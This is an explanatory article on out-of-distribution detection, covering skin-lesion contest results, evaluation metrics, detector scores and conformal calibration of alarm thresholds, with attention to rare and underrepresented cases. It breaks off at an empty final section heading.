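# Out-of-distribution and inconsistency detection, and why it fails on underrepresented groups and sparse data

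## What detectors are asked to flag, and how their errors are counted

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs from the model's training data. An ordinary classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, so it assigns a class even to a picture that belongs to none of them. A detector runs beside the classifier, scores each input by how familiar it looks, and flags the input when the score crosses a chosen threshold. The system then usually defers, which means it withholds its prediction and passes the case to a person. A related task, inconsistency detection, looks for feature values within a single input that do not fit together.

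### A skin-lesion classifier meets new patients

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports a large public contest that used stored images to simulate a hospital applying a skin-lesion classifier built elsewhere to its own patients. Entrants received 25,331 training photographs, taken at clinics in Vienna and Barcelona through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. The photographs covered eight diagnoses, from ordinary moles to melanoma. The 8,238 test images included some from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, and also a ninth category of conditions missing from the training set, such as eczema, psoriasis and scars. The organisers, ISIC (2019), had announced in advance that the test would contain an extra class and that entrants' systems had to identify it.

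On average, the 25 best algorithms put 11% of the ninth-category images in that category, about what guessing among nine answers would achieve, and labelled 47% of them malignant. A clinic that acted on those labels would have cut into many harmless lesions. The top-ranked algorithm recognised 1.6%, although its team had collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts for the purpose. Dermatologists who looked at a sample of the test images recognised 26%, so the task is hard for people too. A later skin-lesion paper, *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, leaves out the ninth-category images, which a clinic cannot do, and tests on the other 6,191.

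An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same mix of patients, diseases, cameras and photographic habits. An image that is rare within that mix is still ID. An image from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). People who install a detector may want it to find any of four things, only some of which are OOD.

### Four kinds of unusual input

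Psoriasis is a new class for the contest's algorithms. Researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift, and they agree that a detector should flag it, because every answer the classifier can choose is wrong. Developers can't prevent it by collecting more data, because some skin diseases are so rare that training on all of them is impossible (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, 2021).

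Some new classes are much harder to detect than others. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of tests, separates near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, near-OOD inputs are photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, and far-OOD inputs include handwritten digits and textures. In the clinic, psoriasis would be near-OOD and an accidental photograph of the ceiling far-OOD. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover most obvious subjects, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD data sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so "near" there partly means "hard to detect". The division between near and far is a convenience, and *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) cites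 recent work that treats semantic shift as a matter of degree.

A familiar disease can also look different from the training images. A melanoma photographed with another camera or in other light is still a melanoma. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule that links them to labels does not. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag it. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that researchers either dropped such images from their tests or counted them as OOD, and objected that models are meant to handle them. Zhang and colleagues accordingly count a blurry dog as ID, because the right answer is still "dog". Medical researchers often use "out-of-distribution" in a wider sense that includes covariate shift. For a skin model trained on images from US clinics, *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*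 (2022) applies the term to images from Australia and New Zealand. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, accept that a high-risk medical classifier may have to reject anything that departs from its training data.

The contest's best algorithm had an accuracy, averaged over classes, of 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona ones. Both clinics had supplied training data, so the gap between them does not show the effect of moving to a new clinic. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) measured that effect in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* by holding whole clinics back from training. They averaged the error rate over successive steps of withholding the least confident prediction. For a classifier that sorted skin lesions into benign and malignant, this average was 0.54% with no shift, 0.80% at the unseen clinics,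 and 49.3% on types of lesion absent from training. A detector that flagged every image from a new clinic would therefore have discarded mostly correct predictions. The increase was larger for chest X-rays, from 15.3% to 23.1% on collections from other hospitals.

Whether the images behind the 49.3% count as a new class depends on the choice of labels. The classifier's only labels were benign and malignant, and the missing lesion types all fit one or the other, so they were not a new class. If the developers had trained it to name each type of lesion, the same images would have been a new class.

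Covariate shift can cause errors that a detector fails to flag. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2026) tested nine image models on six dermatology collections that hold several photographs of each case. On average, the models gave two photographs of the same case different predictions half the time. A score for how typical an image's internal representation was did no better than chance at identifying the photographs that the model classified correctly. The classifier's confidence did better, but only moderately.

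A rare input, such as a melanoma with no pigment, can still be ID. Among the eight training classes, *AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis* counts 12,875 moles and only 239 dermatofibromas, which are harmless fibrous lumps. A new dermatofibroma from the same clinics is as much ID as a new mole.

Finally, an input's features may not fit together. The contest images came with the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion, and Combalia and colleagues suggest that sun damage in the surrounding skin might reveal age. A record that pairs an age of 12 with a picture of badly sun-damaged skin would then be odd, even though each value is ordinary on its own. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, call this a contextual anomaly and give the example of a freezing day, which is normal in the Antarctic but not in the Amazon. An input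 is inconsistent when at least one of its values falls outside the interval predicted for it from the training data. The cause may be a typing error or a patient who is unusual but ID.

### Rare and foreign

The trouble with rare inputs starts with published definitions that classify them differently. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as any point x with p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the density of normal data and τ is a small cut-off. Zhang and colleagues define OOD data more strictly, requiring practically all of it to fall where the ID distribution has practically no probability. A melanoma without pigment can therefore be an anomaly because its density is low, but it is not OOD because its density is not zero.

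A detector cannot easily apply that distinction, since it knows the distribution only through a sample. A presentation that occurs once in 100,000 lesions has a 78% chance of being absent from a random sample of 25,331 images, and if it is absent, a detector cannot tell it from something foreign using the data alone. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, where the distribution is cats, a dog comes from another distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an improbable cat. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding the two are "essentially the same". This is fair as a description of the methods, but the distinction still matters for rare cases like the LaPerm, which can be flagged as foreign even though they belong to the distribution.

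Flagging a rare input is useful when the model is likely to be wrong about it and the flag sends it to a better judge. The 25 best algorithms in the contest correctly identified 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of those without pigment, so flagging the unpigmented ones for a dermatologist would have helped some patients. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reason the same way about a car built to read European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within them, but if the training images hardly showed it, Hodge and colleagues still treat it as OOD for the model, because the model may never have learned it.

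The same flag is an error when it counts as a diagnosis of "none of these", or when the model would have been right and the flag only makes the patient wait longer. In the contest, the 25 best algorithms wrongly put 1.8% of moles into the ninth category, compared with 7% of dermatofibromas and 8% of squamous-cell carcinomas, which are cancers. If the rare inputs come mostly from one group of patients, the unnecessary flags will too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) compares detectors across skin tones because skin tones are unevenly represented in most dermatology data sets.

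### Counting the errors

Suppose that a detector gives ten images the made-up scores below, where higher means stranger, and flags everything at 0.50 or above.

| Image | Origin | Score | Result at threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | ID | 0.08 | correctly accepted |
| Mole | ID | 0.15 | correctly accepted |
| Pigmented melanoma | ID | 0.22 | correctly accepted |
| Scar | OOD | 0.30 | miss |
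| Basal-cell carcinoma | ID | 0.35 | correctly accepted |
| Eczema | OOD | 0.41 | miss |
| Psoriasis | OOD | 0.58 | correctly flagged |
| Melanoma without pigment | ID | 0.66 | false alarm |
| Wart | OOD | 0.74 | correctly flagged |
| Ceiling | OOD | 0.95 | correctly flagged |

A false alarm is an input that the detector flags but should have accepted, and a miss is an input that it accepts but should have flagged. In this example, one of the five ID images is a false alarm (20%) and two of the five OOD images are misses (40%). A threshold of 0.70 would remove the false alarm, but the detector would then also miss psoriasis. The flag rate is the share of a group's inputs that the detector flags, whether correctly or not. At a threshold of 0.50, it is zero for the moles and one in two for the melanomas.

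Every threshold trades one error against the other, so researchers like to use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require one. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random ID input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The five OOD and five ID images in the table form 25 OOD-ID pairs. The scar outranks three ID images, eczema and psoriasis outrank four each, and the wart and the ceiling outrank all five. The detector therefore ranks 21 of the 25 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

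FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 0.66. The detector then also accepts the scar, the eczema and the psoriasis, and FPR95 is 60%. Without the unpigmented melanoma, which is a rare case, the threshold could drop to just above 0.35. The detector would then accept only the scar among the OOD images, and FPR95 would be 20%.

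### Two terms that change meaning

The meaning of "false positive rate" (FPR) depends on which class an author calls positive. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) call ID inputs positive, as OOD papers usually do, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector fails to flag. They report that their method, ODIN, cut the rate of these errors from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test. Outlier detection uses the reverse convention, in which a false positive is a normal observation that the detector flags. Ruff and colleagues use the statistical term for this, a type I error.

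A paper's topic also doesn't reliably indicate which inputs it counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues write about OOD detection but call OOD inputs positive, so their FPR at 95% is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. To catch all five OOD images in the table, the threshold must fall to 0.30, which also flags the basal-cell carcinoma and the unpigmented melanoma. The same ten scores give an FPR of 40% under this convention and 60% under the other. AUROC is the same under both.

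"Coverage" is also ambiguous. Hodge and colleagues use it for data coverage, or how densely the training set samples a region of the input space. Statisticians who predict intervals use it for interval coverage, or how often the interval contains the true value. A method that predicts patients' ages can have 90% interval coverage overall and still fail badly where data coverage is thin, on kinds of patients with few examples in the training set. Bungert and colleagues plot "risk-coverage" curves, which use a third sense of coverage, the share of cases that the system still answers.

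### From outlier tests to neural networks

The rival conventions come from statistics, a field much older than machine learning. In the nineteenth century Benjamin Peirce devised a rule for discarding suspect measurements, and in 1950 Frank Grubbs published a test for a single outlier that is still in use. In 1969 Grubbs defined an outlier as an observation that deviates "markedly" from the rest of its sample, which covers rare values from the same distribution as well as values from a different one. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) starts from this definition. Hawkins's 1980 definition, quoted in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023), adds the suspicion that "a different mechanism" produced the observation. According to *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023),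 statisticians already distinguished contaminants from good observations drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which extreme values are fairly common.

Those statisticians were cleaning a finished set of observations, whereas a deployed classifier has to judge each new input as it arrives. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established the usual test for this problem, which is to train a network on one data set, mix its test images with images from another, and report how well a score separates the two, with AUROC among the measures. Their score was the highest class probability from the network's final softmax step. This probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own, since a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%. It can still help with detection,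 which depends only on the order of the scores, because foreign inputs tended to get lower probabilities than familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the baseline separated test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did much worse when the foreign inputs resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

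## How a detector scores an input

The softmax baseline uses only the probabilities that a network outputs, and later detectors differ mainly in which numbers they use instead. A typical image classifier turns an image into a list of features (2,048 in the widely used ResNet-50). A final layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A detector can compute its score from the probabilities, the logits, the features or the image itself.

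### Five common scores

Write fᵢ for the logit of class i. Softmax gives that class the probability pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). With the sign turned so that higher means stranger, the baseline score of Hendrycks and Gimpel is

1 − maxᵢ pᵢ

This is close to 0 when the network puts nearly all the probability on one class, and highest when the classes share it evenly.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back one step and used the logits. Leaving out a scaling constant that is usually 1, their energy score is

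E = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

A familiar input tends to produce a large logit for some class, which makes the energy low. Softmax discards part of this information, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. Liu and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 photograph with a photographed house number from another data set, SVHN. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

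Across six OOD data sets, energy cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on images of textures. Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the density of the training data. That link is loose because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not fix the overall level of the logits.

The Mahalanobis score uses the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treated each class as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud of feature vectors. They computed the mean μᵢ of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around their class means. For an input with features z, the score is

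minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

This is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with differences weighted more heavily in directions where the training features vary little. All classes share the covariance Σ, so for a class with few examples, it is estimated almost entirely from the other classes. When a CIFAR-10 network was tested on telling CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, the score reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for softmax. Lee and colleagues raised it to 0.991 by slightly altering each image before scoring it and combining scores from several layers.

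*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. The method scales every feature vector to length 1, and the score is the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example:

‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two distances. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the means and one matrix but can misjudge classes that are not shaped like Gaussians, while the neighbour score can follow any shape but has to store the training features. The paper's compromise is to draw boxes around clusters of training examples and count how many of an input's features fall outside the nearest box. Older tools such as the local outlier factor also use neighbours.

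A developer can fit a density model p to the training data, using raw pixels or a network's features, and score an input x by its negative log-likelihood, −log p(x).

### An example in which they disagree

Suppose a network reduces each image to two features. Its training set has four cats, at (−4, 2), (−4, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), and four trucks, at (4, 2), (4, −2), (2, 2) and (2, −2). The truck logit equals the first feature, and the cat logit is its negative. The class means are (−3, 0) for cats and (3, 0) for trucks, and within each class the variance is 1 in the first feature and 4 in the second. The neighbour score uses k = 1 without the scaling to length 1, and the density model is a single Gaussian fitted to all eight points.

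| New input | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), among the trucks | 0.0025 | −3.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.63 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 0.50 | −0.69 | 9 | 2.83 | 3.68 |
| (3, 0), at the truck mean | 0.0025 | −3.00 | 0 | 2.24 | 4.13 |
| (3, 8), off to one side | 0.0025 | −3.00 | 16 | 6.08 | 12.13 |
| (9, 2), far beyond the trucks | below 0.0001 | −9.00 | 37 | 5.00 | 8.23 |

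Mahalanobis distance ranks the input at (9, 2) as the strangest of the five, with a score of 6²/1 + 2²/4 = 37. Softmax and energy rank it as the most familiar because it lies so far on the truck side. They rank (0, 0) as the strangest, but the density model peaks there, although no training image lies at that point. A better density model, with one Gaussian per class, would rank the five inputs as Mahalanobis does. That ranking is also flawed, because it makes (3, 0) the most familiar input although the nearest truck is 2.24 away. Softmax and energy cannot distinguish (3, 8) from an ordinary truck. They rank all five inputs in the same order only because the two logits here are exact opposites.

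The table is not enough to determine which of the five inputs are OOD. The one at (3, 8) could be an unusual truck or a kind of animal that was not in the network's training data.

### Doubt and distance

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot solve this problem. A detector's user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution. But softmax and energy scores measure how unsure the network is between the labels it knows, while Mahalanobis and neighbour scores measure distance in features the network learned to separate those labels. A network trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog a truck, because nothing in its training rewarded features that set dogs apart.

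Li and colleagues trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) to 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The test was hard because the network had learned from only a few classes, and one of them, cats, closely resembles dogs.

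Networks trained on ImageNet learn from 1,000 classes, so their features should carry more information. To measure how much, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned to tell ID and OOD images apart from the features of both, an advantage no real detector has. On new images, the oracle still could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the hardest OOD set, ImageNet-OOD, which shows objects outside the 1,000 classes.

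A distance score could in principle do better than the oracle, because it isn't limited to a flat boundary as a linear classifier is. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the shortfall (1 minus the oracle's AUROC) an irreducible error for every score based on those features. In practice, though, the best of six standard scores consistently did worse than the oracle.

Much of the gap between the detectors and the oracle came from features irrelevant to the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They computed Mahalanobis distance using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. A deployed detector could not use this method, because the choice of directions depends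 on the OOD images. For one network, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD images made the score worse at detecting textures and nature photographs.

Scores based on logits produced both false alarms and misses. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes a network's prediction uncertain even though the photographs are ID. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6, so a detector that caught the OOD images would also flag many of the ID photographs. Pictures of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet class, got scores similar to those of ID images, so a detector would miss most of them. Over 14 networks and three OOD sets, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

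Li and colleagues found similar failures in text, using a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. FPR95 was 83% to 88% on pairs from a question-answering data set, which is a different task. It was at least 95% on sentence pairs written about image captions, but this is weaker evidence of failure because those pairs use the same three labels as the training data. This is covariate shift, and many users would want the detector to accept such pairs.

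### Why likelihood can mislead

A density model describes the ID data directly and needs no labels, but it can still miss OOD inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own test images. The models seemed to capture low-level pixel statistics more than what the pictures showed.

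Even a perfect model of the ID density gives a detector only one of the two densities it needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), and the model gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID values that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct ID model, −3 has a very low density and so scores as very strange, although it is far more likely to be ID than OOD. The AUROC of this model works out at 0.86. Under a badly wrong model, centred far to the left, larger values score as stranger, and the AUROC is 0.92, the best possible.

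High density is also a poor guide to what typical data look like when there are many dimensions. Take a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away. An input at the centre would therefore be scored as the most familiar, even though it resembles no sample. One remedy is to flag inputs whose distance from the centre is unusual. Li and colleagues object that the choice of distance is arbitrary, since the centre would count as typical if the test used the average of the 3,072 values instead.

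Likelihood can even make a common group look strange because its members vary. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that has accurately learned the frequency of every breed will score dogs as stranger than cats. That score doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

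Their experiments also show that a model that fits the ID data better can be worse at detection. They gradually moved the covariance of the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score towards the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The model's fit to ImageNet features worsened, while its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) cites this result as independent support for its own analysis of feature covariance, and reports a similar gap between detectors and an oracle on other data. Newer generative models still have this problem. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures, and it could often reconstruct them from noisy copies even though it had never trained on them.

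### Where the scores work

Despite these objections, the scores do well on many benchmarks. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 0.90 for softmax and 0.92 for neighbour distance. Results for ImageNet depend heavily on the OOD set. Averaged over three networks, neighbour distance reached 0.94 on textures but only 0.57 on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set. Softmax reached 0.71 on SSB-Hard. Their own score measures how much an input would add to the diversity of a class's training examples. It reached 0.97 on nature photographs and 0.75 on SSB-Hard.

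Their score did just as well when they computed it from 1% of the training images, about 13 per class. But the networks had already learned their features from the full training set, so this doesn't show that the score would work where data were scarce from the start.

Measuring doubt between known labels also makes sense when the aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and found that simple probability scores were the best at identifying misclassified ID images, but no family of scores was best at detecting OOD images. On convolutional networks trained from scratch, energy and the largest logit performed best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images differed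 more from the ID images. On vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained versions, scores that measure how badly a simplified model reconstructs the features did better.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also partly address the problem of irrelevant features. They kept only the leading directions of the ID features, using no OOD data. This improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but the score was still not in the best group. They then tried to use the geometry of a network's features to predict which scores would suit it. The predictions worked when transferred from one convolutional network to another, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers they were about as good as a random shortlist of the same length.

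### Richer features

Li and colleagues agree that training on more varied data usually helps when a network lacks the features that set OOD inputs apart. They tested networks up to the largest version of DINOv2, which learned general image features from internet-scale data without labels. On ImageNet-OOD, its oracle still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and the ordinary scores did worse than the oracle. Some of the large gains from pretraining arose because several of the best networks had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

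A more accurate classifier does not always provide better features for detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Average detection performance improved with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then declined.

Networks trained on a single kind of image, as many medical ones are, can fail to detect images of a different kind. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that every class in a set of tissue slides shares the look of a tissue slide. Because that look does not help separate the classes, training tends to erase it from the features. In six of their eight image collections, the features varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. If a satellite photograph differs from a tissue slide mainly in the erased directions, the two can end up with similar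 features, and no score computed from those features can recover the difference.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to also predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This raised the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC over the eight collections from 0.912 to 0.956 for other kinds of image, and from 0.724 to 0.776 for new classes of the same kind. DINOv2's own features reached 0.996 on other kinds of image but only 0.623 on new classes, so they are useful for detecting a satellite photograph among tissue slides but poor for detecting an unknown tissue. Ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 on the narrow collections lowered its AUROC on other kinds of image from 0.996 to 0.914.

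### Showing the network some outliers

Developers can also train a network on examples of OOD data, which gives it some information about the missing p(x | OOD). When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network to give high energy to a large collection of web images, its average FPR95 fell from 33% to 3.3%.

Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a set of outlier images. They confirmed that this helps detect most new classes, but it did not improve detection of handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers in training. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy photographs, by more than 10%.

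They also tried adding a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Li and colleagues tested other remedies that did not use outliers. Combining feature and logit scores did not consistently beat using either alone. They also tested a measure of the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, which many researchers regard as the principled basis for detection. It became less useful as the training set grew, because the model's uncertainty about its labels shrank while the OOD inputs remained just as different from the training data.

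Li and colleagues deny that OOD detection is inherently difficult, and call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But that probability depends on what the OOD inputs will look like, which can't be learned from ID data alone. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about OOD inputs. Developers state this assumption when they choose outlier examples, and leave it implicit when they use a distance formula. A hospital or carmaker needs a detector whose assumption fits the inputs it expects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard to achieve for self-driving cars, where the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

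## Setting the alarm threshold from a limited sample

A score only ranks inputs from familiar to strange, so the developer still has to choose a threshold. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach observe in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that people often choose it by intuition or by looking at a plot, and then can't say how often the detector will flag ordinary inputs by mistake. Developers usually estimate this rate by scoring a calibration set, a sample of ID examples held back from training. Training examples are unsuitable because the model has adapted to them, so they tend to score as more familiar than new inputs from the same distribution.

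### From calibration scores to p-values

Suppose a developer has 100 calibration images and wants the detector to flag at most 5% of ID inputs. The developer can set the threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score. A new ID image is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking of the calibration images and itself, so it has a 5 in 101 chance (just under 5%) of scoring above that threshold. The more obvious choice, the 95% quantile of the calibration scores, is slightly too low. It leaves five calibration scores above it, so it is the sixth-highest score, and a new ID image has a 6 in 101 chance (5.9%) of scoring above it.

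Conformal prediction builds in this correction. Given n calibration scores sᵢ, a new input x with score s(x) gets the p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most α, the target false-alarm rate. If 30 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as x, its p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031, and the detector flags it at a 5% target but not at a 1% target. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out the guarantee that the detector flags a new ID input with probability at most α. This holds for any sample size, any ID distribution and any score that the developer fixed before looking at the calibration set.

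The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scored inputs at random would satisfy it, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but would catch only 5% of OOD inputs.

It also requires the calibration examples and the new ID input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that measurements taken over time or across a region often don't, because neighbouring values depend on each other. Covariate shift also breaks the condition. If a hospital calibrates on photographs from one camera and then switches to another, the false-alarm rate can be far from 5%.

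The developer can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. This works only where the calibration examples and new inputs overlap, because weighting cannot make up for a region with no calibration examples. If most new inputs come from a region with only a few, those few get nearly all the weight and the threshold becomes unstable.

### One calibration set

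The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but a deployed detector uses only one. If its 100 images happen to include too few strange-looking ones, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will raise too many false alarms until someone recalibrates it.

The size of this effect depends only on ranks. Replace each calibration score with the share of all ID inputs that would score higher. If the score is continuous, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores then has a false-alarm rate equal to the fifth-smallest of 100 such numbers, which follows a Beta distribution. Bates and colleagues give the general rule, which they take from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). If ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down, the realised false-alarm rate follows

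Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

With a 5% target and 100 calibration examples, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. About nine in ten sets give a rate between 2.0% and 8.9%. With 1,000 examples, the distribution is Beta(50, 951), the standard deviation is 0.7 points, and the range narrows to between 3.9% and 6.2%.

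Novello, Dalmau and Andeol checked the rule in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024). They divided 530,000 images of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose an alarm threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates followed the predicted Beta distribution almost exactly.

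Published averages can hide this variation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports false-alarm rates between 4.93% and 5.23% at a 5% target, from 20 repetitions of several artificial problems with 250 to 2,500 calibration examples. These must be averages, because the rate from a single set of 250 calibration examples has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

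A developer who wants assurance that the false-alarm rate will stay below the target with their particular calibration set needs a higher threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the Beta distribution to find a threshold that achieves this with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure of staying below 5% with 100 examples, the developer must raise the threshold from the fifth-highest calibration score to the second-highest, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2.0%. With 1,000 examples, the threshold moves only from the 50th-highest score to the 41st, and the average rate is 4.1%. Raising the threshold also lets more OOD inputs through, so the extra assurance weakens detection most when calibration data are scarce.

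### How many of the flags are wrong

A 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most flags are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches them all, it will also flag about 49 of the 980 ID inputs, so roughly 70% of its flags are false alarms. The expected share of wrong flags is the false discovery rate. To limit it to α, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values.

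Bates and colleagues proved that this procedure works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. But it often needs very small p-values, and a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To flag a single OOD input among 1,000 at a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which takes at least 9,999 calibration examples.

They also adjusted the p-values so that the guarantee would hold for at least 90% of calibration sets, and compared both versions on seven data sets with a target false discovery rate of 20%. On handwritten digits, the ordinary p-values kept the rate at 20% on average, but a tenth of the trials had rates of 27% or more. With the adjusted p-values, a tenth of the trials had rates of 17% or more, but the share of outliers caught fell from 42% to 10%. On data from space-shuttle sensors, where the outliers were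 easy to find, the share caught fell only from 98.1% to 98.0%.

### One average for everybody

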